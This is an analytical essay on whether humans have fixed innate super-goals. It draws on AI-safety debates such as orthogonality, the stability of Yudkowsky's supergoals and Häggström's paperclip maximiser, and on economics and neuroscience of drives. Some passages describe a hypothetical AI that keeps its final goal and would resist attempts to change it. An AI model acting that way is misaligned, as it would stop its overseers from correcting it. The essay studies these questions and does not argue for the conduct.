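# Do humans have built-in top-level goals they cannot revise, and what evidence would settle it?

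## Where the claim comes from and what it says

Some writers on human motivation, and some on artificial intelligence (AI), hold that people are born with one or a few top-level goals, and that upbringing, experience and argument can change only how they pursue those goals. The usual candidates are survival, reproduction, pleasure and status. Opponents reply that people sometimes come to want new things for their own sake, or that human wants have no top level.

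A student studies late into the night to get a good grade. She wants the grade because it should help her get a job, and she wants the job because it pays. If a friend keeps asking what each thing is for, she may mention a flat, children, or her parents' respect, but eventually she will have no further reason to give. A defender of the claim expects such questions to end at the same short list of goals for everyone. A critic can accept that the questions always end somewhere but doubt that they all end at the same goals, or that the student's answers would end at the same goals twenty years later.

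### Goals, drives and reward signals

The student's grade is an instrumental goal, meaning that she wants it only as a means to something else. A final goal, which many writers call a terminal goal, is something a person wants for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who warn of disaster from advanced AI, give an example in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone likes orange juice for its taste, but opens the car door only to get to the shop that sells it. If they learn that the shop has run out, they lose their reason to open the door but should like juice as much as before. A person can also want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means, as when the juice drinker also values the vitamin C.

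A super-goal is a final goal that all of a person's other goals serve and that serves none of them. If a person has a few super-goals, every other goal serves at least one of them. Somebody who cares about music, her children and justice, each for its own sake and none for the sake of the others, has three final goals and no super-goal. Every chain of reasons stops somewhere, but it doesn't follow that they all stop at the same goal, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother.

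The claim adds that the super-goals are innate and fixed. It helps to distinguish goals from the machinery that produces them. An innate drive is genetically specified circuitry that makes some states attractive or aversive without prior learning. Hunger and pain are the standard examples. A drive can be inborn and permanent without being supreme; hunger, for example, may be only one of many drives. A learned goal is acquired during life through experience, culture or reasoning. It may begin as a means to something else and later be valued for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a driver who first takes a certain road only to buy groceries, but after the hundredth trip has grown fond of it and feels a twinge on moving to another city.

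A reward signal is a brain signal that strengthens or weakens whatever the person has just done or thought. It shapes a person's goals but need not be one of them. A child who practises the piano because praise feels good may grow into an adult who wants to play Schubert well. The signal helped create that desire, but the adult does not necessarily play to obtain the signal.

### The word "supergoal"

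The term "supergoal" comes from early writing on how to build safe AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposes a design for an AI that would reliably benefit people, based partly on a distinction between supergoals and subgoals. It defines a subgoal as a state whose desirability depends on what it is predicted to lead to, and a supergoal as a state whose desirability does not. In chess, winning is the supergoal, and pieces and strong positions are valuable only because they help a player win.

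He shows with numbers how desirability passes down the chain. If taking an action scores 23.75 and not taking it scores 8.94, the action is worth the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to the action inherits 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If something further up the chain loses value, so that the action is worth only 10.06, the event drops to 8.35 without anyone reconsidering the event itself. Similarly, if the student learned that employers never look at grades, her grade would lose the part of its value that came from the job. Subgoals therefore shift with every change in the world or in beliefs about it, while the supergoals can stay constant.

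The claim that humans have fixed super-goals applies this picture to people, whose lower goals would keep changing while their top goals stayed the same. Yudkowsky did not apply it to people himself. His "supergoal" is also closer to a final goal than to a super-goal, because a system may have several. And he did not think a top-level goal had to be permanent, even in a designed machine. He describes "probabilistic" supergoals, which a mind can regard as possibly wrong or incomplete, and says a mind has a motive to resist change only when it takes its supergoals to be correct by definition.

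He was blunter about humans, writing that there is no clear way to point to a single level of the mind where the supergoals are. Depending on how one looks at it, they could be a person's stated philosophy, the emotions, or pain and pleasure. He called the whole arrangement a "godawful mess". He explained that evolution built many simple behaviours as separate pieces of brain machinery long before general reasoning appeared, and that general reasoning was then added as a layer on top, crudely connected to what was already there. A designer, by contrast, can start from one clean goal and derive the rest.

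Yudkowsky was answering people who did believe in human supergoals. He reports often meeting the objection that pleasure and pain are the ultimate supergoals of humans and a necessary part of any mind, so every sufficiently intelligent AI will be selfish. He grants that pleasure and pain look like supergoals in people, but points out that decisions are steered by the anticipation of pleasure or pain, since the feeling itself arrives too late to affect a choice already made. He also disputes the more general claim that whatever registers success in a mind must become that mind's real goal. If the indicator always displaced the thing it indicates, he argues, an indicator of the indicator should displace it in turn, and so on without end. He is arguing only that minds need not work this way, so it remains open whether humans happen to be pleasure-seekers, which the design of machines cannot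 settle.

The same text also describes how people outgrow their values. Children choose between moral beliefs by simple rules of thumb, and later choose between the rules themselves, favouring qualities such as consistency and the absence of obvious bias. Yudkowsky attributes this growth to a tangle of interacting influences, and he wanted a tidier equivalent in his AI. In 2001, at least, Yudkowsky, who did most to put supergoals at the centre of AI safety, thought people's philosophies could be remade.

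The debate over these designs on the SL4 mailing list centred on whether a machine's top goal would stay the same. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) compared Yudkowsky's goal hierarchy, which had friendliness to humans at the top, with his own planned AI system, Novamente, which had no built-in hierarchy. He doubted that a top goal would survive repeated self-modification. A system that made a small error about what counts as friendly would use the faulty notion to guide its next change, and the errors could accumulate. Forbidding changes to the concept would hardly help, he argued, because the meaning of any concept depends on all the others around it. He also observed that people tend to keep their concepts in line with those of the people they often deal with. If he is right, a person's goal might stay the same for a lifetime because of the company they keep, so its constancy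 would not prove that it was inborn.

Two months later, in a thread titled "supergoal stability", Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, whose stability nobody can predict from first principles. Yudkowsky, the best-known user of the word "supergoal", which began as a term for machines, answered that anyone who sees a mind's self-improvement as mere drift has missed the other forces driving it. He also warned that anyone who wants to build such a mind must go beyond analogies, including analogies with human moral reasoning.

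In later writing, Yudkowsky and Soares keep this view of humans. They write that people entertain arguments for changing "apparently final goals" and are sometimes moved by them. In their example, a person at first sees no reason to care about the enslavement of strangers, then comes to think that it matters. They take this to be a change in whom the person ultimately cares about, not just a change in strategy or prediction. They are right to include the word "apparently", since a believer in super-goals would say that the person had always wanted approval or peace of mind and had found a new way to get it.

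### Why the question matters in the debate on AI

A well-known argument for expecting danger from advanced AI rests on the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, a machine far cleverer than any human might care only about making paperclips, and might turn the world, including its people, into paperclips. Many readers find this odd because they expect something so clever to notice that the goal is foolish.

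Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn that reaction into an argument. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, from general human intelligence, which includes the ability to step back and ask what matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and drop it. A superintelligent machine is supposed to exceed humans in virtually every domain, so they argue that it should be able to do this too. Anyone who disagrees has to hold that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but fail to act on the result. Müller and Cannon reply that all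 four claims conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Much of the argument depends on that fact, but they cite no psychological research for it. Their examples do not establish it either. The person who counts grains of sand is imaginary, and the adult who lets the child win may have wanted a pleasant afternoon from the start. In that case, winning was an instrumental goal and no final goal has changed.

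The mathematician Olle Häggström replied directly in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal but denies that it would normally change it. The machine needs a standard to compare its goal with a rival, and until it switches, its only standard is the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will therefore judge both goals by how many paperclips would result, and will nearly always keep its own. Häggström allows exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it complies. The maximiser would then give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

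The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why so intelligent a machine could not see that preserving ecosystems is worthier than making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which switched for that reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then to pursue that. This answer is consistent for a machine whose goal is stipulated in a thought experiment, but it would be too easy if applied to people, because any change of heart could be attributed to a deeper goal they had all along.

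Häggström tentatively suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion rather than a mark of higher intelligence. In his view, people search for the meaning of life because they lack clear insight into what their final goals are, "if we even have final goals, which is open to debate". They try one aim after another until something resonates, and meanwhile they are easily swayed by social and cultural pressure. The closest human parallel he can think of to the machine's single-mindedness is an addict who robs his old mother to pay for heroin.

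This remark contains two answers to Müller and Cannon. The first is that people may have final goals that never change but that they cannot see clearly, so that what looks like revision is a series of guesses about those goals. The second is that people may have no final goals, and so have nothing to revise. Either answer would block the inference from humans to machines, which assumes that people have final goals and change them by thinking. The claim that humans have fixed super-goals is a stronger version of the first answer. If people only ever change their means, then human history contains no example of what the superintelligent machine is supposed to do. Refuting the claim would show that one kind of mind can revise its final goals, but it would not complete the inference, because a machine with a different design might still keep its own.

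Others start from the same facts about humans but reach the opposite conclusion to those who invoke fixed super-goals. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) asked why writers on AI safety so often picture an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with one final goal that nothing inside the system can modify. In this picture, the goal sits in an outermost layer, a "wrapper", which controls when the system uses each of its abilities, but they cannot control it. Nostalgebraist objects that humans have no such wrapper. Their goals often change, and they often welcome the change, whereas a system with a wrapper would try to prevent it. Yet people became far more capable than other apes, so great capability evidently does not require a fixed top goal. The answer matters because an AI without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open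 to persuasion, as people are.

The replies on the forum LessWrong mostly dispute the step to AI, not the description of people. One answer argues that goals may start out unstable and settle later, because a mind whose aims keep shifting works against itself. In its example, Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon, so the human Alice has reason to chain up the wolf, or to bargain with it and become a single agent with one compromise goal. *Will AI be able to rethink its goals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than nostalgebraist and suggests that a machine with an unchanging reward function might still reinterpret what counts as rewarding, as people can change what gives them pleasure. Someone who believes in human super-goals could accept all of this, since they agree that people's goals change and ask only whether final goals ever do. Nostalgebraist doesn't separate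 changes in final goals from changes in other goals, so the premise about humans is as untested here as it was in Müller and Cannon's argument.

### Four positions

Answers to the question about humans fall into four groups, which we can tell apart using the example of the student and her grade.

On the **fixed super-goals** view, everything the student wants, now or later, serves an inborn goal that she cannot alter. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held a view of this kind when he wrote that nature has placed mankind under two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure. If he was right, medicine, marriage and the grade all matter to her because she expects them to bring pleasure or prevent pain, and anything that replaces them will matter to her for the same reason.

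Another view is that **innate drives are fixed, but the goals built on them can be revised**. The student was born with hunger, a dislike of pain and perhaps a liking for company, and reasoning will not rid her of them. These drives helped form her wish to be a good doctor, but she may now want that for its own sake, and may one day stop wanting it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds a version of this view, in which one part of the brain supplies innate drives and another learns. Evidence that people have inborn drives supports both this view and Bentham's, so it cannot show which is right.

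The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can criticise and replace any of their goals, wherever those goals came from. In his view, inborn inclinations give people a starting point but don't limit which goals they can end up with.

**No ordered goals.** The student's wants form no hierarchy with a top. Quintin Pope, in his answer to nostalgebraist, describes human values as something like a continuous distribution over possible values, which depends strongly on the situation and shifts as new situations arise. He compares it to a bell curve, in which no single sample is the "true" one. The student may care about one thing in the examination hall and another at her grandmother's bedside, with no master goal to reconcile the two. If Pope is right, the question her friend keeps asking, what it is all for, has no single answer. She can still change, though, and work out compromises when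 her values conflict.

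## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

All four positions can explain why the student works late, so her late nights give no reason to prefer one of them. To choose between them, we need situations where their predictions differ. People who believe in fixed super-goals also have to say beforehand what would prove them wrong.

In *Science*, a lecture on how scientific theories differ from their imitations, Popper (1962) described how he came to insist that evidence must be able to count against a theory. In Vienna in 1919 he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child's case, and Adler explained it by feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper answered that it must now be thousand-and-one-fold. He illustrated the problem with two men, one who pushes a child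 into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory fits both, since the first man may need to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by comparison, made the risky prediction that stars close to the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse, and photographs could have shown that they did not.

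The idea that everyone ultimately seeks status explains the two men as easily as Adler's theory did, because one may want people to fear him and the other may want them to admire him. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that a confirmation counts only if the theory could have failed. He still thought Adler's work contained important ideas that might one day become testable. The same may be true of the claim about super-goals. It is hard to test as it stands because it makes four assertions, any of which could be false while the others are true.

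### Four claims in one

The claim is that a certain goal is innate, that it takes priority over all of a person's other goals, that every healthy person has it, and that none of them can revise it.

An innate goal doesn't have to last. Children grow milk teeth without being taught to, and then lose them. The wish to stay close to one's parents might be like this, governing a small child's life but not an adult's. A learned goal can also last. Nobody is born understanding Portuguese, but people who grow up with it can't decide to stop understanding it. Similarly, a woman whose parents taught her to serve God above all else might be unable to give up that goal at fifty.

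A prisoner on hunger strike shows that other goals can outweigh his desire for food. But he is still hungry, and his strike is not evidence that hunger is learned, that some healthy people lack it, or that he could reason himself out of feeling it.

A supreme goal should win whenever the person sees that it conflicts with another goal. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom by mistake is not a counterexample, because they may still want to live more than anything. The claim is harder to test if there are several supreme goals. A defender who lists survival, reproduction, pleasure and status can connect nearly any action with at least one of them. They can cite reproduction if a mother gives up her life for her child, or survival if she runs away. Evidence could count against such a list only if the defender also says which goal wins when two of them conflict.

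A defender can also protect the claim that every healthy person has the goal by calling anyone who lacks it unhealthy. The philosopher Antony Flew's "true Scotsman" story, which appears in Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy*, illustrates this move. A Scottish newspaper reader learns of a sex attacker in England and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. When he then reads about a Scottish offender, he says that no *true* Scotsman would. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, argues that the move is not always fallacious, for instance when the dispute is about how to define or classify something. Doctors can reasonably exclude a severely depressed patient from a claim about healthy people if they diagnosed the depression on other grounds. But if they call the patient ill only because the patient is willing to die, no healthy person could ever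 be a counterexample to the claim that survival is the top goal.

The claim is true only if all four assertions are true. Suppose someone gives the first an 80 per cent chance, and each of the others an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones are true. They should then give the whole claim a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. So even excellent evidence that babies are born with certain drives can leave the claim more likely false than true.

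### Three meanings of "cannot revise"

A lawyer who cares above all about her standing among other lawyers might ask herself why it should matter what near-strangers think of her, find no good answer, and stop wanting their esteem. This would be revision by reflection, in which her own reasoning about the goal changes it.

Perhaps the reasoning convinces her but doesn't change the desire. She moves to a village where nobody knows what a senior partner is, takes up other work, and finds after some years that she no longer cares. This is revision by self-training, in which a person changes a goal indirectly, through habit, exposure or choice of surroundings. People also use this method to keep a goal. *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, a forum post, counts a weaker drive towards loyalty among the costs of quitting a job or cutting off friends.

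Finally, a stroke or a drug might remove the lawyer's desire for standing without her thinking about it, which would be revision by outside intervention.

Evidence about one of these routes is often weak evidence about the others. If a stroke removed the lawyer's ambition, that would not show that she could have reasoned it away. Similarly, a goal that survives argument might still change through habit. People rarely lose a fear of spiders by learning that most spiders are harmless, but gradual exposure often works. A defender who claims only that no argument can change a super-goal can therefore accept that brain damage sometimes does. A single clear case of change by any route would refute the stronger claim that nothing can change a super-goal.

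The critics Müller and Cannon also need revision to come from reflection, because they expect a superintelligent machine to think its way out of a foolish goal. A drug that changed what people ultimately want would not support their argument. Some cases are mixed, as when a person takes a drug to get rid of a desire. Her reasons explain why she took the drug, but the drug changed the desire.

Overriding a goal is different from revising it. A hunger striker overrides his hunger but still wants to eat, so his refusal is evidence about which of his goals is stronger. Evidence of revision would have to show that he had stopped wanting something for its own sake, and that the want did not return when circumstances changed back. Whether a rational agent would ever choose to change its final goals is a separate question from whether it could.

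### How a goal can survive any counterexample

Even with the claim divided this way, a defender can protect any part of it by redescription, which means restating the goal whenever a counterexample turns up. Häggström did this when he told Lindenfors that a paperclip maximiser that switched to a worthier goal had never been a paperclip maximiser.

The same method works for anyone. If a man wants money until he is forty and God afterwards, we can say that he always had one goal, "money until forty, then God". "Final goals never change" is then true of every possible creature, but only because of how we have chosen to describe them, so it doesn't help us predict what the man will want at sixty.

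Häggström's answer is more defensible than this comparison suggests, because his thought experiment stipulates the machine's goal. But later in the same paper he admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of the theory he is defending. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would not go on caring only about paperclips. He doubts that such truths exist, but he gives no reason to rule them out in his answer to Lindenfors.

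In online discussions of AI, some people turn the answer into a general rule that a goal an agent would trade for another was never terminal. Suppose a machine makes green paperclips until it meets a stronger machine that wants only blue ones, and it agrees to switch. Under the rule, it must have wanted paperclips of any colour from the start. The rule is stricter than Häggström's view, which allows that a paperclip maximiser would really change its final goal if a stronger machine promised it enough paperclips. The rule implies that paperclips were never that maximiser's final goal, even though it gave up the goal to get more of them.

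Calling a value "terminal" need not imply that it is permanent. In *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, JoshuaFox leaves open whether humans have terminal values that are clearly distinct from instrumental ones, but writes that any such values are complex, often contradictory and changeable. On this usage, we could investigate whether a person's terminal values have changed.

Defenders of a fixed human goal may also be tempted to redescribe counterexamples. *Will AI be able to rethink its goals* treats suicide as evidence that intelligent beings can override the biological objective of survival, then considers the reply that avoiding suffering is the more powerful imperative. This reply is reasonable as it stands, because it replaces survival with another candidate that rules out some behavior survival allowed. For example, if it is correct, nobody would knowingly accept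 a long and painful illness to spare a stranger the same illness. If somebody does, and the defender answers that guilt would have hurt them even more, we should ask what that person could have done that would have counted against the theory. The same question applies to psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately seek only their own good.

Restating a goal can also be the right thing to do, if the new statement leads to a new prediction that could turn out to be false. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), a survey of how economists deal with unstable preferences, mentions a shopper whose preference between ice cream and winter boots changes from January to July. Hardly anyone would say that her deepest tastes had changed, because she still wants to be comfortable and only the weather is different. We can test this explanation, because it implies that an unusually cold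 July should bring back her interest in boots.

A subtler defence is that people have fixed preferences all along but discover them late. Economists call one version the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that choices settle into a stable, consistent pattern once people have enough experience, feedback and incentive. This resembles Häggström's suggestion that people try one life goal after another until something resonates. As Jacobs points out, no experiment can refute the hypothesis unless its supporters say how much experience is enough. The claim that people have a super-goal has the same problem if they may take sixty years to discover it.

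### Fixed tastes as a method

Some economists deliberately assume that preferences are fixed. The best-known defence of this assumption is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), whose title means "there is no disputing about tastes". They took this to mean that people don't argue about tastes, just as they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Mises Daily's article of the same title objects that, in ordinary speech, someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now would say that their tastes had changed.

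Stigler and Becker deal with such cases by moving the fixed tastes to a deeper level. In their model people buy goods in order to produce the things they really want, which the model calls commodities. One example is the appreciation of music. A person's satisfaction is

U = U(M, Z),

where M is music appreciation and Z stands for everything else. The listener produces M from the time she spends on music and from her "music capital", the skill that past listening has built up. Suppose that a beginner gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of Schubert and an experienced listener gets three. The price of a unit has fallen from sixty minutes to twenty, so the experienced listener will want more units. She seems to have acquired a taste for Schubert, but the function U is the same as before.

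With heroin, by contrast, past use means that it takes more of the drug to produce the same euphoria. If the user still wants nearly as much euphoria when it takes more heroin to produce, he will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. On this account, fashions come and go because people have a steady desire for social distinction, and a new style gives its wearer less distinction as others adopt it.

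Stigler and Becker proposed to choose between fixed and changing tastes by asking which assumption explains more. They did not claim to have proved that tastes are fixed. If economists can always say that tastes have changed, they will stop looking for other causes. Assuming fixed tastes makes them look for a change in prices, incomes or skills, and economic theory limits what effects those changes can have. The model also predicts, for example, that a tax will reduce addicts' use of a harmful drug only slightly but will affect a beneficial habit more. Stigler and Becker admitted that their hypothesis is "trivial" in one sense, since it only requires economists to apply standard economic logic as far as it will go, but they thought it demanding because economists could no longer leave hard problems to psychologists.

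Critics doubt that the method escapes the arbitrariness it was meant to cure. Jacobs quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who saw little difference between saying that listening to music changes the taste for music and saying that it changes music's ability to produce relaxation. He also cites Sobel's complaint, in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (2005), that the modeller is free to choose the amount of human capital, how it works and even which commodities people are supposed to want. If behaviour changes and nothing else observable does, an economist can suppose that something unobservable changed. Jacobs therefore calls the stability of preferences, strictly speaking, "a matter of definition", and judges the model in its pure form practically irrefutable. He thinks it would need to specify which factors change people's skills or preferences, and how.

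Other critics pointed to addicts who check themselves into clinics, which would be odd if they were already satisfying their preferences as well as they could. Becker replied that addicts may have made a reasonable bet before they knew how strong the addiction would become.

In a field experiment reported in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) used a randomised programme that changed the opportunities open to people. They measured willingness to take risks, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences between individuals. Taken at face value, this conflicts with the idea that everyone has the same tastes. A defender of that idea could still attribute the differences to experience and say that people's deeper tastes are identical.

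The success of the method would not show that people's tastes really are fixed. Assuming fixed tastes can help researchers find explanations that others miss, even if tastes sometimes change. The method also doesn't require a super-goal, because in the function U, enough of Z can make up for a loss of M. A person could have perfectly fixed tastes and still care about several things for their own sake, with none taking priority over all the others.

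### What rewording does to the evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how much a change of wording can matter. Suppose we start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that survival is supreme, against the rival hypothesis that it is one final goal among several. A stranger is trapped in a burning building, and anyone who goes back in will certainly die. Under the first hypothesis, the chance that a bystander will go in knowing this is 1 in 10,000, which leaves a little room for lapses. Under the rival, the chance is 1 in 20.

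We watch one bystander, who clearly understands the danger and goes in. This was 500 times as likely under the rival hypothesis (1/20 versus 1/10,000), so the odds for the survival hypothesis fall from 9:1 to 9:500. Its probability is now 9/509, or about 2 per cent.

Now suppose a defender rewords the hypothesis as "survival is supreme unless something outweighs it". Like its rival, this version gives a 1 in 20 chance that the bystander will go in, so when the bystander goes in, the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the defender remains 90 per cent confident. But the odds would also have stayed at 9 to 1 if the bystander had remained outside, because both hypotheses give that a 19 in 20 chance. Nothing we might see at the fire could count against the reworded hypothesis, because it gives every outcome there the same chance as its rival does.

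Some evidence could still count against a narrower version of the claim. If survival is supreme except when one's own children are in danger, the chance that someone would die for a stranger is still only 1 in 10,000, so this bystander would count against the narrower version just as heavily.

The result also depends on how reliable the report is, and even a small risk of error can greatly weaken it as evidence. Suppose that when no knowing sacrifice takes place, observers still report one 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because the bystander expected to get out alive. The chance of a report is then about 1 per cent if survival is supreme and about 6 per cent if it isn't. Because a report is only about six times as likely if survival isn't supreme, the probability that survival is supreme is still about 60 per cent after one report.

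It also matters that we chose the fire before we knew what the bystander would do. If we had instead searched 100,000 such fires for a sacrifice, we would have expected to find about 10 even if survival were the top goal, and about 5,000 if it were not. Finding one sacrifice would tell us almost nothing about whether survival is the top goal, so we would have to count them all.

### What the four positions predict

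Each position can be worded so loosely that no evidence could count against it. Deutsch's supporters could blame every failure to change a goal on the lack of a good enough argument. People who believe human goals have no order could treat any inconsistency as support, so they should accept a stable ranking of goals across many situations as evidence against their view. Defenders of fixed super-goals have to name and rank those goals before seeing the results. If they add that people cannot see their own super-goals, they can't also cite what people say about themselves as support.

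The table gives each position in a form that could fail.

| Evidence | Fixed super-goals | Fixed drives, revisable goals | Any goal replaceable | No ordered goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The named goal wins every conflict that the person understands, in all healthy people. | Everyone feels the same basic drives, but people sometimes act against each of them for a learned goal. | People who have changed their minds act on the new goal even at the expense of the old one. | The winning goal varies with the situation, even when the person's beliefs stay the same. |
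| Self-report | Asking "what for?" leads everyone to the same short list. | The answers end at learned goals as well as at drives. | The answers differ widely, and some people can give the arguments that changed theirs. | The answers shift with the setting and the wording, and some go round in circles. |
| Brain inspection | Every choice depends on circuitry for the named goal, which develops without learning. | Innate circuits for drives exist alongside learned values that differ between people. | Innate circuits may exist, but they do not limit which goals a person can learn. | Several systems compete, and none consistently controls the others. |
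| Brain intervention | Disabling the circuitry for the named goal removes the motive for everything else. | Disabling a drive leaves some of the goals that grew out of it intact. | A new urge may appear, but a person who can still think clearly can criticise and reject it. | Some wants change in some situations, and no single change affects them all. |
| Attempted revision | Only the means change, and people drop a new aim once it stops serving the named goal. | Learned final goals can change, but the drives remain. | Any goal can change, including those closest to the drives. | Priorities shift without settling into a lasting order. |

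## Which goals could be built in before birth

Biology limits which top-level goals could plausibly be innate. A newborn has no concept of death, money or reputation. If a goal about one of these is innate, something in the newborn's brain must later become linked to the concept once the child forms it. A dislike of bitter tastes needs little more than taste receptors with the right connections, but it is much less obvious how genes could produce a desire for status in a brain that can't yet represent other people's opinions.

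### Two parts of the brain

In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (last revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts to account for what genes can and can't supply. The part he calls the Learning Subsystem "learns from scratch", meaning that its output becomes useful to the animal only through experience. He puts more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume in this part, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. Genes specify most of its wiring, and it sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

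Genes also set the learning part's overall layout and its rules for learning, but they don't supply its contents. Byrnes compares it to a program that can master either chess or Go, depending on which game its designers reward it for winning. A squirrel and a person may learn in roughly similar ways, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts because its brainstem rewards that.

An example from mice shows why Byrnes thinks the division is necessary. Mice run from a dark shape growing larger overhead, which is often a diving bird, without having learned to. The visual cortex may also come to recognise such shapes, but it learns its patterns, so the genes cannot specify which of its neurons will respond to this one. The escape reaction therefore needs a separate, prewired detector in the brainstem. He thinks people have similar detectors for things such as heights, screams and the taste of nutritious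 food.

Innate drives differ from explicit goals. Getting out of debt is an explicit goal that depends on learned ideas about money and lenders, and no hypothalamic circuit is about debt. When Byrnes writes of innate drives behind altruism, he means circuitry that helps explain why people sometimes find it attractive to help others, and he doesn't expect each circuit to match an English word. A list of super-goals could therefore be misleading, because there may be no single circuit for "survival" or "status".

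Byrnes does hold that all motivation ultimately comes from the steering part. He argues that if you keep asking a person what a goal is for, as the student's friend did, the answers must end at something that person finds attractive or unpleasant in itself, and that only innate drives can provide such an endpoint. This is a claim about where wants come from, so it does not imply the fixed super-goals view, though the two sound similar. A drive could give rise to a desire that no longer serves it, as with the pianist who first practised for praise.

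*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint, provides some biological evidence for the division. Several teams have recently mapped the whole mouse brain, sorting its neurons by the genes they use, and found thousands of types. Most neurons are in the cortex and the cerebellum, but the greatest variety of types is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Different areas of cortex mostly repeat the same types.

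According to the preprint, this pattern arises because the two parts grow differently. A learning region grows mainly by adding copies of the same units, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network, so its neurons multiply much faster than its cell types. A steering region needs a new circuit for each innate reaction, so its number of cell types rises steeply as it grows.

The maps are independent evidence, but the interpretation is not, because the preprint credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. The preprint also hasn't been peer reviewed. We can't infer the number of drives from the number of cell types, because some specialised circuits do things we wouldn't call goals. Swallowing, for example, takes a brainstem circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. Still, a region full of small, specialised circuits is more likely if animals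 inherit many separate drives than if they inherit one master goal.

The same preprint notes that puberty, body fat and social dominance change the relative strength of innate drives. The wiring that allows these changes may be inherited, but a person's priorities can still differ between ages eight and eighteen without any learning or reflection.

### Why genes can't simply point to an idea

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has used a problem in AI to argue that most abstract goals can't be innate. Suppose engineers want to build a machine that values trees. They expect it to learn what a tree is, but before training they can't know where in its network the concept will be stored, or in what form. So they can't write code in advance that reads how many trees the machine believes there are and rewards it accordingly.

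Turner argues that genes can't specify a circuit that makes people afraid when they think about death. Each child has to form the idea of death, and it probably involves different neurons in different people. He says the same about recognising that someone has higher status, thinking about one's family, and seeking power. Signals from the eyes, tongue and skin are different because they arrive along nerves whose positions genes determine, so a prewired circuit could detect something like a cute face and trigger a reward.

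If this is right, genes can reward certain sights, tastes and bodily states, but can't directly reward survival, reproduction or status. Nearly everyone might still fear death. Supporters of the argument point out that death would prevent people from getting almost anything else they care about, so anyone who understands death has a reason to avoid it. Survival would then be an instrumental goal that almost everyone shares, rather than a super-goal.

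One reply is that genes could specify an idea through rough examples. They might, in effect, encode a few crude samples of trees, and a circuit could then search the developed brain for the neurons that respond most strongly to them. For death, the samples might describe a state that follows grave illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. The match needn't be exact, so people who believe in ghosts and people who don't could both end up fearing death. But illness and helplessness are themselves fairly abstract, so the genes would first need a way to specify them.

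Both sides cite children's behavior as evidence. Very young children put themselves in danger without any apparent fear of dying, as the reply predicts if the fear can't develop until a child has the idea of death. Turner's supporters answer that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If the fear were built in and triggered by the idea, they say, it should appear as soon as a child grasps the idea. The two accounts therefore make different predictions about whether children who understand death, but have not heard adults treat it as terrible, already fear it.

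Different people's brains might also store the same ideas in much the same places. A growing brain might always learn edges first, then shapes, then people, each in a predictable region, so that a built-in circuit could check the right region. Turner objects that people born blind develop a very different layout, yet care about others as much as sighted people do. This is evidence against a circuit that relies on the sighted layout, but not against one that finds people by voice or touch.

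Chicks seem to show a way round the problem. Soon after hatching, a chick follows a large object moving nearby, which in nature is nearly always its mother, and then learns to recognise her. Because the initial cue is so crude, chicks can also become attached to people, as we'd expect. Turner and Quintin Pope reply that a moving shape is a sensory cue, so their argument allows for this. That is true, but the example shows that a simple cue can produce a lasting attachment to something that no gene describes. The attachment also depends on which moving object the chick encounters, so it is a poor model for a goal that is the same in everybody.

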